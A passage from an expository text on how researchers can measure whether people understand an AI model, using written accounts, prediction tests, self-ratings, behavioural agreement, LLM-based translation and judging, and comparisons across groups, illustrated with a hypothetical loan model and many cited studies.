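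The scoring key may be part of the reason. It gave 12.5 points for saying that the AI prefers healthier enemies, because the designers wanted that and the AI generally did it. But at decision 6, the AI attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen both displays, and whose reasoning matched the key, wrongly expected it to attack a healthier enemy, while another who had seen neither display predicted correctly. When a reference rule is only generally true, people who understand it, can state it and apply it carefully will still mispredict some decisions.

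Among participants who hadn't seen the reward bars, those with experience of strategy games or an engineering degree course tended to describe the AI better, but their backgrounds made little difference to their predictions. A better understanding of this AI should have improved their predictions too, so part of their advantage in describing it may have been a vocabulary for such systems.

### Feeling that one understands

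People often overestimate how well they understand how things work, which is a problem for researchers who would ask them whether they understand instead of collecting accounts and predictions. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

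People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Frequent users of an AI system could easily make this mistake because they are good at operating it.

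Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Their system predicted the risk that a borrower would default on a loan, and coloured each fact about the borrower by how much it raised or lowered that risk. Forty people took part supervised by video call, and 107 took part online unsupervised. They explored the system, wrote 50 to 100 words about how it worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw their results. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts.

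| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated themselves above 4 before they had seen any explanations. Only the supervised participants rated themselves lower after writing an account, and they also spent longer writing it, about 11 minutes compared with 7. Answering the prediction questions changed the ratings little in either group. The online participants lowered their ratings significantly only after they learned their results.

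Participants predicted the model poorly. Supervised participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The questions were hard, since most asked people to choose the correct one of five risk ranges, and on average people were only about one range off. Their scores still contrast with their self-ratings, especially online, where people felt more confident and predicted worse.

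When people rate themselves lower after writing an explanation, some of the fall may be a general loss of confidence rather than a discovery of gaps in their knowledge of the model. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion. Either way, the timing of the question matters, because people will give some of their highest self-ratings right after reading an explanation.

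Baer and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they understood how the AI worked, but never told them their test results. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood. With heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups predicted barely better than chance and almost nobody in them could state the rule. The ratings fell as the heatmaps got worse, but they would still greatly overstate how well people understood the AI from the worst heatmaps.

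The ratings were even less informative about individuals. Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they were helpful and complete. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (correlations of .65 to .83), but none of the five had an average correlation above .24 with prediction accuracy. In the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations with accuracy were .28 to .43, and in the other groups they were mostly near zero.

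However, the near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% shouldn't count against the ratings. Scores in these groups varied little more than they would have if everyone had guessed, so there was almost no difference in ability for the ratings to correlate with. The 85% group is a fairer test, because some people in it did predict well. Most correlations there were also close to zero, though the one for helpfulness was .25.

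### What each measure can support alone

A study that collects only accounts can report what people believe about a model and which of those beliefs are wrong. Neither of the other measures provides this. If someone predicts 12 of 20 cases correctly, a trainer can't learn from the score what to correct, but can learn it from a written answer about where the highlighted area is. Accounts are also suitable evidence for a claim that people can pass the rule on, for instance to a customer who asks for a reason. They don't show how well people would cope with real cases, and someone who gives a wrong account may still be able to predict the model.

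Accurate predictions alone support the claim that people can predict the model on cases like those in the test, with the same aids. In Baer and colleagues' study, the participants who predicted accurately could see the heatmap, and most would probably have done far worse without it, because the curves were designed to be unreadable on their own. A short test also leaves accuracy uncertain, since a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 92%. Even on a long test, a high score doesn't show which rule a person followed unless the likely rules give different predictions for some of the cases.

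Self-ratings alone support claims about people's confidence and satisfaction. These can be worth knowing because people who think they understand a system are less likely to ask for help with it. But researchers need people's accounts of the rule or their predictions to show that an explanation taught them something about the model. Showing that people know the rule and can also use it requires both from the same people, as in the curve experiment.

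## Can an account be graded by what it enables instead?

Forward simulation tests the person who wrote an account. Researchers can also test the account itself by having somebody else follow it and measuring how often the result matches the model's output. The share of matches is the behavioural agreement. The engineer's reference had to pass the same test before grading began, but here accounts are graded by the test instead of against the reference.

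### Following an account through 1,000 applications

Person A wrote that high debt or a recent missed payment means refusal, which matched two of the reference's four propositions. Suppose the updated loan model has decided 1,000 applications and approved 600, including 60 from people whose debt payments were above 40% of income and who got their loans only because they had spent five years in one job. Someone who follows A's account and takes "high debt" to mean above 40% will refuse these 60 and agree with the model about everyone else. The behavioural agreement is 94%, although A stated only half of the propositions. One of the two that A left out, that income level plays no part, did not lower the agreement, because someone who never considers income makes the same decisions as someone who knows it is irrelevant.

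Person B knew all four propositions but believed that the model also refuses everyone over 60. Suppose 100 of the approved applicants are over 60, including 15 of those who needed the long-service exception. Person C wrote only that high earners are approved, so the follower has to guess who counts as a high earner and what happens to everyone else. The follower might approve the better-paid half and refuse the rest. If the model approved 400 people in the better-paid half and 200 in the other, the follower would be right about 700 applicants, made up of the 400 approved in the better-paid half and the 300 refused in the other.

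| Person | Harmonic mean from text | Agreement on all 1,000 | Agreement on the 60 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 94% | 0% |
| B | 0.89 | 90% | 75% |
| C | 0 | 70% | 50%, if half are in the better-paid half |

A now scores higher than B, because B's false belief about age affects more applicants than A's ignorance of the exception. C gets only a little credit, because approving everyone would already agree with the model 60% of the time.

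These percentages depend on who applies. In a town with one large, old employer, 300 of 1,000 applicants might need the exception, and A's agreement would drop to 70% even though A's knowledge hadn't changed. The percentages also depend on how the follower reads the text. Suppose 80 applicants with clean payment records have debts between 40% and 50% of income, and 20 of them qualify for the exception. A follower who takes "high debt" to mean above 50% will approve all 80, including 60 who should be refused, and will still refuse the other 40 people who need the exception. Those 100 errors reduce agreement to 90%.

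Rules that seldom apply can matter most. A clerk who relied on A's account would tell 60 people not to bother applying for loans they could have had. In a hospital, the harm could be much worse. If a model recommends a drug to everyone with a certain infection except the 5 in 1,000 who are allergic to it, an account that omits the allergy agrees with the model in 99.5% of cases, but a doctor who relied on it could kill a patient. Reporting agreement separately for the cases that each rule decides helps reveal such omissions.

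### Turning an account into a program

Following an account through 1,000 applications by hand is slow, but a language model can turn the account into a program that does it in seconds. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) used this idea to measure how interpretable programs are. One copy of GPT-4 explained a program in plain language, and another checked the explanation for programming jargon. A third tried to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The researchers then compared what the two programs did. To grade a person, a researcher would replace GPT-4's explanation with the person's account.

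Bashir and colleagues tested 20 computer-written programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94.0% of the time. A different program picked at random from the same 20 matched the original 73.3% of the time, partly because much of the game consists of workers collecting resources. The gap was similar for the results of matches against ten opponents, with 84.0% agreement for the rebuilt programs and 61.5% for the randomly picked ones.

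The researchers also added lines of code that didn't change how the programs played. With 10 such lines, the rebuilt programs matched 86.6% of actions, and with 23 lines they matched 73.2%, no better than a random program from the set. Bashir and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the score works, because clutter makes a program harder to understand. It also means that a low score can come from a bad explanation of quite simple behaviour.

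Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, applied the method to people's written accounts of their own strategies. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose spots in a virtual parking lot. They paid a lot if they picked the same spot and got a discount if they picked different spots of the same colour. Afterwards they described their strategy in writing. Claude Sonnet 4 first removed descriptions that were too vague to identify a strategy, then wrote at least five programs for each of the rest. The researchers ran these programs on the parking lots each pair had seen and discarded most descriptions because even their best programs did not closely match the pair's choices.

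Some accounts can't be turned into a program. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), most people who had played a card game with a partner described their strategy vaguely or as intuition. One wrote, "Just try to play my cards when it felt right." As with missing answers, the researcher should report how many accounts were too vague to follow.

The opposite problem is a translator that repairs a vague account. A language model may write a debt limit near 40% into the program because lenders often set one there, even though A never mentioned a number. A would then get credit for information the translator added. Such repairs may have helped GPT-4 in another test by Bashir and colleagues, in which it rebuilt all ten ordinary programs. These performed tasks such as computing factorials and square roots, which a good programmer could code from little more than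 the task's name.

Taking the best of several programs makes this worse. Bashir and colleagues took the best of five for each explanation, arguing that there were too many possible programs for anyone to find the right one by chance. But there are far fewer plausible loan rules. If five programs set "high debt" at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, the best one will be exactly right however little A knew. Averaging the five programs' scores gives a fairer grade.

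*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) offers a partial safeguard. A language model described strategies and then turned them into code. The researchers had the code rewritten if it failed technical checks, but didn't correct bad strategies. A translator for the loan accounts should also flag applications the text doesn't settle, instead of guessing, and shouldn't see the model's decisions.

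The researcher can measure the translator's own contribution by asking it to write a program without an account. In MicroRTS, GPT-4's best program written this way reproduced only 42.0% of the original's match results, so the explanations clearly mattered. Lending is more familiar to the translator, and if it reached 85% agreement from general knowledge alone, A's 94% would be much less impressive.

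### Testing one rule at a time

Overall agreement doesn't show which statement in an account is wrong. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, propose testing each rule across a dataset and reporting three figures:

- *Coverage*: the share of cases to which the rule applies.
- *Validity*: the share of those cases in which the rule is right.
- *Sharpness*: how much the rule excludes, so that a vague rule gets a low figure.

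If 300 of the 1,000 applicants have debt payments above 40% of income, A's debt rule has a coverage of 30%. The model refused 240 of them, so the rule's validity is 80%. A's rule about missed payments has a validity of 100%. A trainer can look at the 60 people who got loans despite their debts and find out what A missed.

Zhou and colleagues show how badly a rule can fail when people base it on one example. They studied a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, using attribution scores, which estimate how much each word pushed the model towards its answer. In one sentence, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 out of a maximum of 1. People might naturally conclude from this that even more positive words, such as "flawless", score at least as high. This rule covered 1.6% of the words in the dataset and was right for only 3.1% of those.

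Widening the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1 raised validity to 90.4%. But about 71% of words have scores in that range, so sharpness fell to 28.6% and the rule gave very little information about positive words. A clerk who writes that heavy debts "can affect the decision" similarly avoids error by being vague.

Zhou and colleagues test claims about attribution scores, which may not be faithful to the model. An account of a loan model is better checked against the model's decisions. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) does this for computer-generated rules that explain single decisions. A rule is acceptable only if the model makes the same prediction for everyone in the dataset who fits it. A's debt rule would fail because of the 60 exceptions. That standard is sensible when a bank gives a customer a rule as the reason for a refusal, but it's too strict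 for grading people, since it treats a rule with a few exceptions like one that is nearly always wrong.

### Giving the account to a novice

A program can show that an account contains enough information, but not that people could use it. To find out whether they could, the researcher can give the account to someone who doesn't know the model and test them on new cases.

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, tested descriptions this way on 400 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. One participant described the rule, and another, who saw only the description and a new grid, had to draw the result. For 354 of the puzzles, at least one description worked, but only about half of the individual attempts succeeded. The researchers kept only descriptions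 by people who had just solved the puzzle themselves. People who could apply a rule therefore often failed to describe it well enough for someone else to apply it.

In the successful descriptions, remarks about what to pay attention to and ways to check the result were each about as common as instructions. A grader who counts propositions would give no credit for the remarks or the checks, but they may let a reader correctly interpret an ambiguous sentence.

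A novice can fail because the account is bad or because the task is hard. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) found that a written strategy taken from a strong agent's work did not help weaker agents, but two of three improved sharply when they also got code to carry it out. The text was evidently sound, but its readers lacked the skill to use it. Some novices should therefore get the engineer's reference instead of a clerk's account. If they also do badly, the clerk's writing is probably not the main problem.

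### Experts on unfamiliar objects

Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, tested explanations by people who had learned a skill from examples, much as a neural network does. Participants learned to sort unfamiliar computer-generated 3-D objects into categories P and Q without being told what distinguished the two. They practised with feedback for an average of 19 blocks of 40 trials, until they were right about 80% of the time or better. These new experts then sorted more objects and explained each decision in writing for readers who had never seen the categories.

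Four novices performed at chance without help and modestly but significantly better with the experts' explanations. Seeing only the expert's decision helped them more, and adding the explanation to the decision did not help further. The novices fell back to chance when the researchers told them that the same explanations came from other novices. So the benefit of an explanation depended partly on whether people thought it worth using, and a study that compares accounts should present them all as coming from the same kind of source.

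Explanations that pointed to a particular part of the object tended to help most. Novices given one about a shadowy triangle "at the end of the neck vein" got 77.7% of answers right. General descriptions, such as "P is smooth, dark and curvy", tended to do badly. Novices given that description got every answer wrong, though they had rated it 99.4 out of 100 for understandability.

Some of these explanations led novices to wrong answers because the expert had misclassified the object. The expert wrongly put the "smooth, dark and curvy" object in category P, so novices who also chose P were wrong about the object but agreed with the expert. The same happened with an explanation that called an object "more similar to P than Q", after which only 2.5% of answers were correct. Both explanations did very well if they are judged by how well they convey the explainer's own judgement. Likewise, a researcher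 studying a loan model should compare the novice's answers with the model's decisions, not with whether the borrowers repaid.

Other explanations failed even though the expert had been right. "P has light and straight nerve tail" scored 91.3 for understandability, but no novice who read it sorted the object correctly. The words are easy to understand, but a novice doesn't know which part is the nerve tail or how light it has to be. Novices also rated how well each explanation accounted for the decision, and these ratings barely correlated with understandability (0.07). After three of the novices had trained on the task, they thought the explanations accounted for the decisions better but were no easier to understand. The experts weren't good judges either, and rated their own failed explanations 84 to 100.

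The study had 13 participants, and its main comparison included only four novices, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. People also lack ready words for such objects, though they have them for debts and missed payments. But the study gives a good reason not to treat readers' judgments of an account's clarity as a measure of its usefulness.

### When LLM judges and learners disagree

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, graded explanations both by comparison with an expert's text and by their effect on learners. "Ultra-strong" machine learning is a term from 1988 for systems that can teach people what they have learned. The test is whether people who study the machine's explanation do better on new cases than people who study only examples:

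- Explanatory effect = mean performance with the explanation − mean performance without it

If clerks who read an explanation of the loan model score 0.75 on new applications and clerks who saw only past decisions score 0.70, the explanatory effect is the difference, 0.05. Earlier trials, starting with one in 2018 that used logic programs, found positive effects.

Ai and colleagues' system, LENS, first learns a strategy as a logic program. Language models trained on code then describe the program in plain English, and another language model combines their descriptions into one explanation. In this study, LENS learned a strategy for finding a single faulty part in an electrical circuit. A good first test divides the parts that could be faulty into two nearly equal groups, so either result rules out about half of them.

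Three LLM judges rated the explanations from 1 to 10, using an expert-written reference for comparison. They rated LENS explanations above hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier trials. Human experts then checked the top-rated quarter and chose explanations that were technically correct.

In the human trial, 144 people went through three learning phases and then tried to choose the best first test in each of 15 new problems about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. Each choice scored between 0 and 1, depending on how much the test would narrow down the possibilities. Forty people learned only from examples and feedback. Another 62 also got the LENS explanations, and 42 got the short texts by human experts that the judges had used as references.

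The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41), so the highly rated explanations gave no detectable advantage over self-learning. A small benefit could have gone undetected in groups of this size, but the ratings had given reason to expect a larger one.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those with the expert texts did much better on circuits than those with LENS explanations or no explanation. This analysis was exploratory. It was one of several ways the researchers divided the participants, and the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

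The likely reason is length. The expert's advice for the last learning phase takes three sentences and amounts to choosing the test "for which the smaller group is largest". The LENS explanation introduces four invented tools, including a "Test Point Evaluator" and a "Circuit Divider", and then gives five steps with sub-points. Ai and colleagues suspect that this overloaded people and that the judges failed to penalise it. The judges may have done so because their instructions listed depth, creativity and level of detail among the things to consider. A judge that only counted matching propositions might have scored the short text higher. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against general quality ratings than against comparison with a reference.

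One case does count against the judges' use of the reference. A language model explained the strategy as counting the parts before and after each test point and choosing the point with the most even split. This is wrong for circuits with branches, where a part can come before the test point and still send power around it. The judges had a correct reference but rated the explanation 8, 6 and 9. They were language models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably catch more errors like this. Trying the strategy on a few branching circuits would have exposed the error without any judge.

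### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

However, the same faulty strategy works perfectly on a circuit without branches. A behavioural test that used only such circuits would give the strategy full marks, while a careful grader with the expert's text could see that it ignores branches.

This is the main weakness of grading by behaviour. Yu and Thompson ran into this problem in a second experiment, where they classified pairs by strategy. One strategy was to choose purple spots whenever there were at least two, and another was to look for the cheapest spot whose colour appeared at least twice. Yu and Thompson had to exclude 36 of the 674 pairs because the two strategies predicted the same choices throughout the second half of the task. A clerk might likewise write that the loan model refuses people from two postcodes. If nearly everyone there is heavily in debt, the account will match the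 model's decisions on those applicants, but it will fail once a new employer moves in and people pay off their debts. With a faithful reference, a grader can mark the postcode rule as false straight away.

Behavioural tests work better when wording is the problem. The engineer's colleague, who described the original loan rule by its approvals instead of its refusals, gets 100% agreement even if nobody listed that version in advance. So does a clerk who writes badly but clearly enough to follow. The tests can also support a clerk who is right about something the reference leaves out.

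Using both methods is most helpful when they give different grades. If an account matches the reference poorly but predicts the model well, the researcher can test each statement that the reference doesn't support by changing only the factor it mentions. Changing an applicant's postcode while keeping the debts and payment record the same will show whether the clerk found a rule that the engineer missed or a coincidence among last year's applicants.

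## Does a high score show that a model is intuitive?

Clerks who describe the updated loan model correctly get the same grade, however they arrived at its rules. One may have guessed them from general knowledge of lending, without seeing any decisions. Another may have worked them out by watching the model approve and refuse people. A third may have been taught them by a trainer and remembered them.

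A model is intuitive if people can state its rules correctly with little or no instruction. Guessing the rules, or working them out from examples, is evidence of this. Repeating them after a training course shows only that the rules can be taught, and unintuitive things, such as irregular verbs, can be taught too.

### Comparing three groups

To tell these cases apart, the researcher can divide clerks into three groups at random and ask all of them how the model decides. The first group never sees the model and has to say how it probably works. The second sees 50 past applications with the model's decisions. The third sees the same 50 applications and also reads the engineer's explanation. Suppose the following shares of each group state each rule correctly, with "high debt" accepted for the debt rule:

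| Rule | Never saw the model | Saw examples | Saw examples and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 40% of income mean refusal | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Five years in one job override the debt rule | 5% | 15% | 90% |
| A missed payment in the past year always means refusal | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| Income level alone plays no part | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Average | 30% | 45% | 90% |

People who had only watched the model averaged 45%, and they could have scored 30% without watching it at all. A researcher who tested only the third group would miss this. They would report 90% and might well call the model intuitive.

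The normalised gain expresses an improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

- Normalised gain = (after − before) / (maximum − before)

If we use the first group's average as the "before" score, the gain from examples is (45 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.21, and the gain from examples and explanation is (90 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.86. So people learn these rules easily with an explanation but have trouble working them out from examples alone.

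People who start high have less left to learn, and the formula allows for this. If clerks start at 80% on another model and examples bring them to 90%, their normalised gain is 0.5, because they gained 10 of the 20 points available. Near the maximum, small changes in score have a large effect on the gain. For people who start at 96%, two more points also give a gain of 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the starting score next to the gain. If everyone can guess a model's rules from the start, the model is very intuitive, but there is no room for a gain.

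Testing the same clerks before and after would need fewer people, but they would learn from the first test what to look for. The groups also have to come from the same population, since experienced loan officers will guess more of the model's rules than new recruits.

### What people assume before they look

A high starting score means only that the model's rules match common assumptions about the task, since the clerks in the first group would have written much the same about any bank's loan model.

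The ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues suggests how strong such assumptions can be. Participants saw a ranked feed and practised with feedback, but nobody explained the algorithm to them, so they correspond to the group that sees only examples. When the algorithm did not use engagement (likes, retweets, replies and views), 44% of participants still named engagement as part of the rule. Some had a reason to do so. For example, ranking by likes would have put 70% of the compared pairs in the same order as the chronological feed. But many probably named engagement because they expect social media to work that way.

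This makes the good results harder to interpret. Of the 133 people whose accounts matched their algorithm strongly or completely, 125 had seen one of the five algorithms that met all three of the researchers' conditions for being predictable. One of these five ranked posts by likes, and it was the only algorithm in the study that most participants described correctly. Some of them had surely worked it out from the feed, but others may have named likes whatever feed they saw. Popowski and colleagues count familiarity as one of the things that make an algorithm predictable, so they don't need to separate the two explanations to support their theory. A researcher who wants to claim that people learned the rule from the feed would need to separate them, and could do so by showing another group the posts in random order and asking how a platform would rank them.

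Prior beliefs can also look like understanding when people work with an AI. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of eight profiles, participants also saw an AI's prediction and which of the two features had supposedly determined it. The researchers made up both the predictions and the explanations, so they could choose when to contradict common beliefs.

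For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", and the values with numbers between 0 and 1. This group knew the least about the AI's reasoning but agreed with it the most, 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names. This is because people who have no beliefs about feature A have no reason to object to how the AI uses it.

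Among those who saw the real names, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. Their agreement with the AI depended far more on its prediction than on its explanation. When the prediction fitted their beliefs, such as a high income for a 24-year-old with a master's degree, they agreed 90.71% of the time if the explanation pointed to education. They agreed 83.57% of the time if it pointed to age, which makes little sense for a 24-year-old. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed 25% of the time or less, whichever feature the explanation named.

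Chen and colleagues measured agreement and did not require anyone to state the AI's rule, but the same thing could easily happen in a test of understanding. If the model does what people expect in every test case, someone who ignores the model and answers from general knowledge will seem to understand it very well.

Renaming the features helps test whether a high score comes partly from what people already expected of the model. If clerks describe the loan model much better when they see "debts" and "missed payments" than when they see "factor A" and "factor B", their expectations probably account for part of the score. However, unfamiliar labels are also harder to remember and write about, so not all of the difference comes from expectations.

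People can fill gaps in a correct explanation with their own assumptions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant which change, such as working more hours, would have led to a different decision. The applicant will naturally assume that working even more hours would do no harm. This can be false if the bank uses a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, because the decision may switch back as the hours increase further. An applicant who wrote "more hours are always better" would have added a false rule to the bank's correct explanation.

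### A rule that people could use but not discover

The 2018 trial that began the line of research behind LENS gives a clear example of a rule that can be taught but isn't intuitive. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave 43 students an invented chemistry problem in which two reactions turned some substances, with names such as "ac" and "an", into others. The students saw a list of these reactions and a few pairs of substances labelled "exothermic" or "not exothermic".

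A pair was exothermic if the first substance turned into the second in exactly two steps, each by either reaction. For example, ac turned into ag, and ag into an, so ac and an were an exothermic pair. People already know this rule from families. If the two reactions are "father of" and "mother of", an exothermic pair is a grandparent and a grandchild.

Twenty-two of the students first tried to find the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one of them was right. The researchers left this student out of the averages. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers on seven questions about pairs of substances. They then read the rule that a learning program called Metagol had worked out, and averaged 5.24 on a second test of the same kind. That is a normalised gain of (5.24 − 1.76) / (7 − 1.76) = 0.66.

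Practice on the first test can't explain most of this gain. Another 21 students did an unrelated task instead of that test and averaged 4.33 after reading the rule, which was not significantly different from 5.24. The starting score may be misleadingly low, though. Guessing would earn about 3 points, and the students probably scored below that because they could also answer "don't know". Measured from 3, the gain is still 0.56.

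The experiment had no group that never saw the examples, but one was hardly necessary because nobody has expectations about made-up substances. A more important limit is that all the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rule was written in. Other people might have found the rule as hard to read as to discover. The questions also tested whether students could apply the rule, not whether they could restate it after reading it.

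An earlier experiment in the same paper examined the effect of recognising a familiar idea behind unfamiliar names. Seventy-eight students saw definitions of four family relations, each labelled only "p". For some students, the definitions used the words "father" and "mother". For others, these were "q1" and "q2", and the family members had two-letter codes. The students answered seven questions about each relation and also had to give p a meaningful name. Two raters judged whether the names were correct, and the researchers counted missing answers and "don't know" separately from wrong names.

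The average scores out of seven were as follows, with the number of students in brackets:

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Students who found the right name applied the definition better. The name itself may not have helped them, because having to name the relation before the questions did not generally raise scores. Perhaps they could name the relation because they understood the definition. Many wrong names were close, such as "grandfather" for grandparent. For every relation except ancestor, students who gave wrong names still answered most questions correctly, so grading only the names would have underestimated their understanding.

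Teaching a rule does not always work, either. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments with simple games where a machine-learned rule made people's understanding worse. This happened when people had to search through too many possibilities to learn the rule and the rule gave them no shortcuts for applying it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) also proposes that a rule brings no benefit if following it takes as much mental effort as a solution that relies on less extra knowledge. The normalised gain from an explanation can therefore be zero or negative.

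### Are shorter rules more intuitive?

Researchers could easily measure how intuitive a model is if counting its rules and conditions were enough. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, doubted that people find shorter rules more convincing, and collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people in five experiments. The main test of length used 158 pairs of machine-learned rules. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases, and people judged which was more plausible. For example, a short rule might be that foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous, while a longer one might list a white veil, closely spaced gills, a silky stalk and two other features.

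People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four topics. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility) and quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for traffic accidents or films.

Some people may have misread "and", thinking that adding conditions makes a rule cover more cases rather than fewer. When the researchers added test questions to screen out people who made this mistake, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but not for mushrooms (0.28). The stricter screening also excluded far more people, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways too.

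Finding a rule plausible is different from being able to guess it or work it out, so these results don't measure intuitiveness directly. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between whether people can apply a rule, whether it fits what they know, and whether they accept it. In one of their examples, a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can repeat this rule after hearing it once, but hardly anyone would guess it, so the model would get almost full marks from a group that had read the explanation and almost none from a group that had never seen the model.

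### Adding a rule that nobody expects

The odd-and-even rule suggests the most decisive test, in which the researcher builds a training version of the loan model with one counterintuitive rule. In this version, the debt rule is overridden by a job change within the past year, rather than by five years in one job as in the updated model. The other rules stay the same. Most people would expect a recent job change to count against an applicant, as the clerk did at the start.

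Clerks who see examples of this model's decisions might give the following answers:

| Account | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The debt, missed-payment and job rules are all correct | The clerk learned from the decisions |
| Debts and missed payments are correct, but a steady job is said to help | The clerk described lending in general, so the correct rules may be guesses |
| Debts and missed payments are correct, and jobs don't come up | The clerk missed the job rule or left it out |
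| Only the job rule is correct | The clerk noticed the surprise and may have found the rest too obvious to mention |
| Everything is wrong or vague | The rules may be hard to discover, or something may be wrong with the test |

Cued questions can settle the two cases where something is missing. If clerks have also read an explanation, stating the job rule correctly shows only that they remember what they read. If they still write that a steady job helps, their expectation influenced them more than the explanation did.

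Comparing the two versions of the model shows how much people's explanations depend on what they saw. Suppose 70% of the clerks who watched the original model write that a steady job helps. If 65% of those who watched the training version write the same, most of the first group were probably describing what they already expected, so their high score on that rule isn't evidence that they learned it from the model. If only 10% do, the model's decisions clearly shaped what people wrote.

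The examples have to include enough cases of each rule for people to notice it. If the job rule decides 60 of 1,000 applications, a random set of 50 will contain about three such cases, and a clerk could easily mistake them for errors. It would be better to include ten such cases, with the same number in both versions. A surprising rule may also attract more attention than an ordinary one, so people who notice it haven't necessarily noticed everything else.

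Some clerks may see the rule but refuse to believe it, much as Saha and colleagues' participants struggled with the fairness rule about rejecting qualified candidates. Clerks should therefore be asked what the model does, "even if it seems wrong to you".

If building a training version is too much work, researchers can check whether the original model already contains a rule that people don't expect. In the three-group example, nobody guessed that income level plays no part, and only 10% worked it out from the decisions. This result is better evidence of what people can learn by watching than the 80% for debts, because most of those people would have mentioned debts anyway.

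### When the score is low

A low score doesn't prove that a model is unintuitive. If even the clerks who read the explanation score badly a few minutes later, the explanation or the test may be flawed.

The reference may be too demanding, for instance if the grader requires the 40% figure. Grading the same accounts again without that requirement will show how much it matters. The question may also be badly worded. Asking "What does the model look at?" invites a list of factors. A question that asks for rules would be "Who gets refused, and are there any exceptions?"

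Vocabulary can also lower scores. In the family experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, students did better on all four relations when the definitions used "father" and "mother" instead of "q1" and "q2", although the logic was identical. The difference was clearly significant only for grandfather. Even ordinary names can be hard to recall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud while they predicted an AI's outputs, and one who had learned from a decision tree said she sometimes couldn't remember its attributes' names. Clerks could have a list of factor names in front of them as they write, but the list would need to include some factors the model ignores so that it doesn't give away part of the answer.

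## Does a high score show that a model is trustworthy?

A clerk who describes the loan model perfectly has shown that people can learn its rules. The bank still has to decide whether to lend money by those rules. That decision is easy to confuse with whether the clerk trusts the model or follows its recommendations.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, here the clerk's belief that the model will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as refusing a loan because the model recommended refusal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people can rely on a system they don't trust, for instance when they have no choice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the difficulty and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI, but not how much they trusted it. In *Enhancing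 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance on an AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

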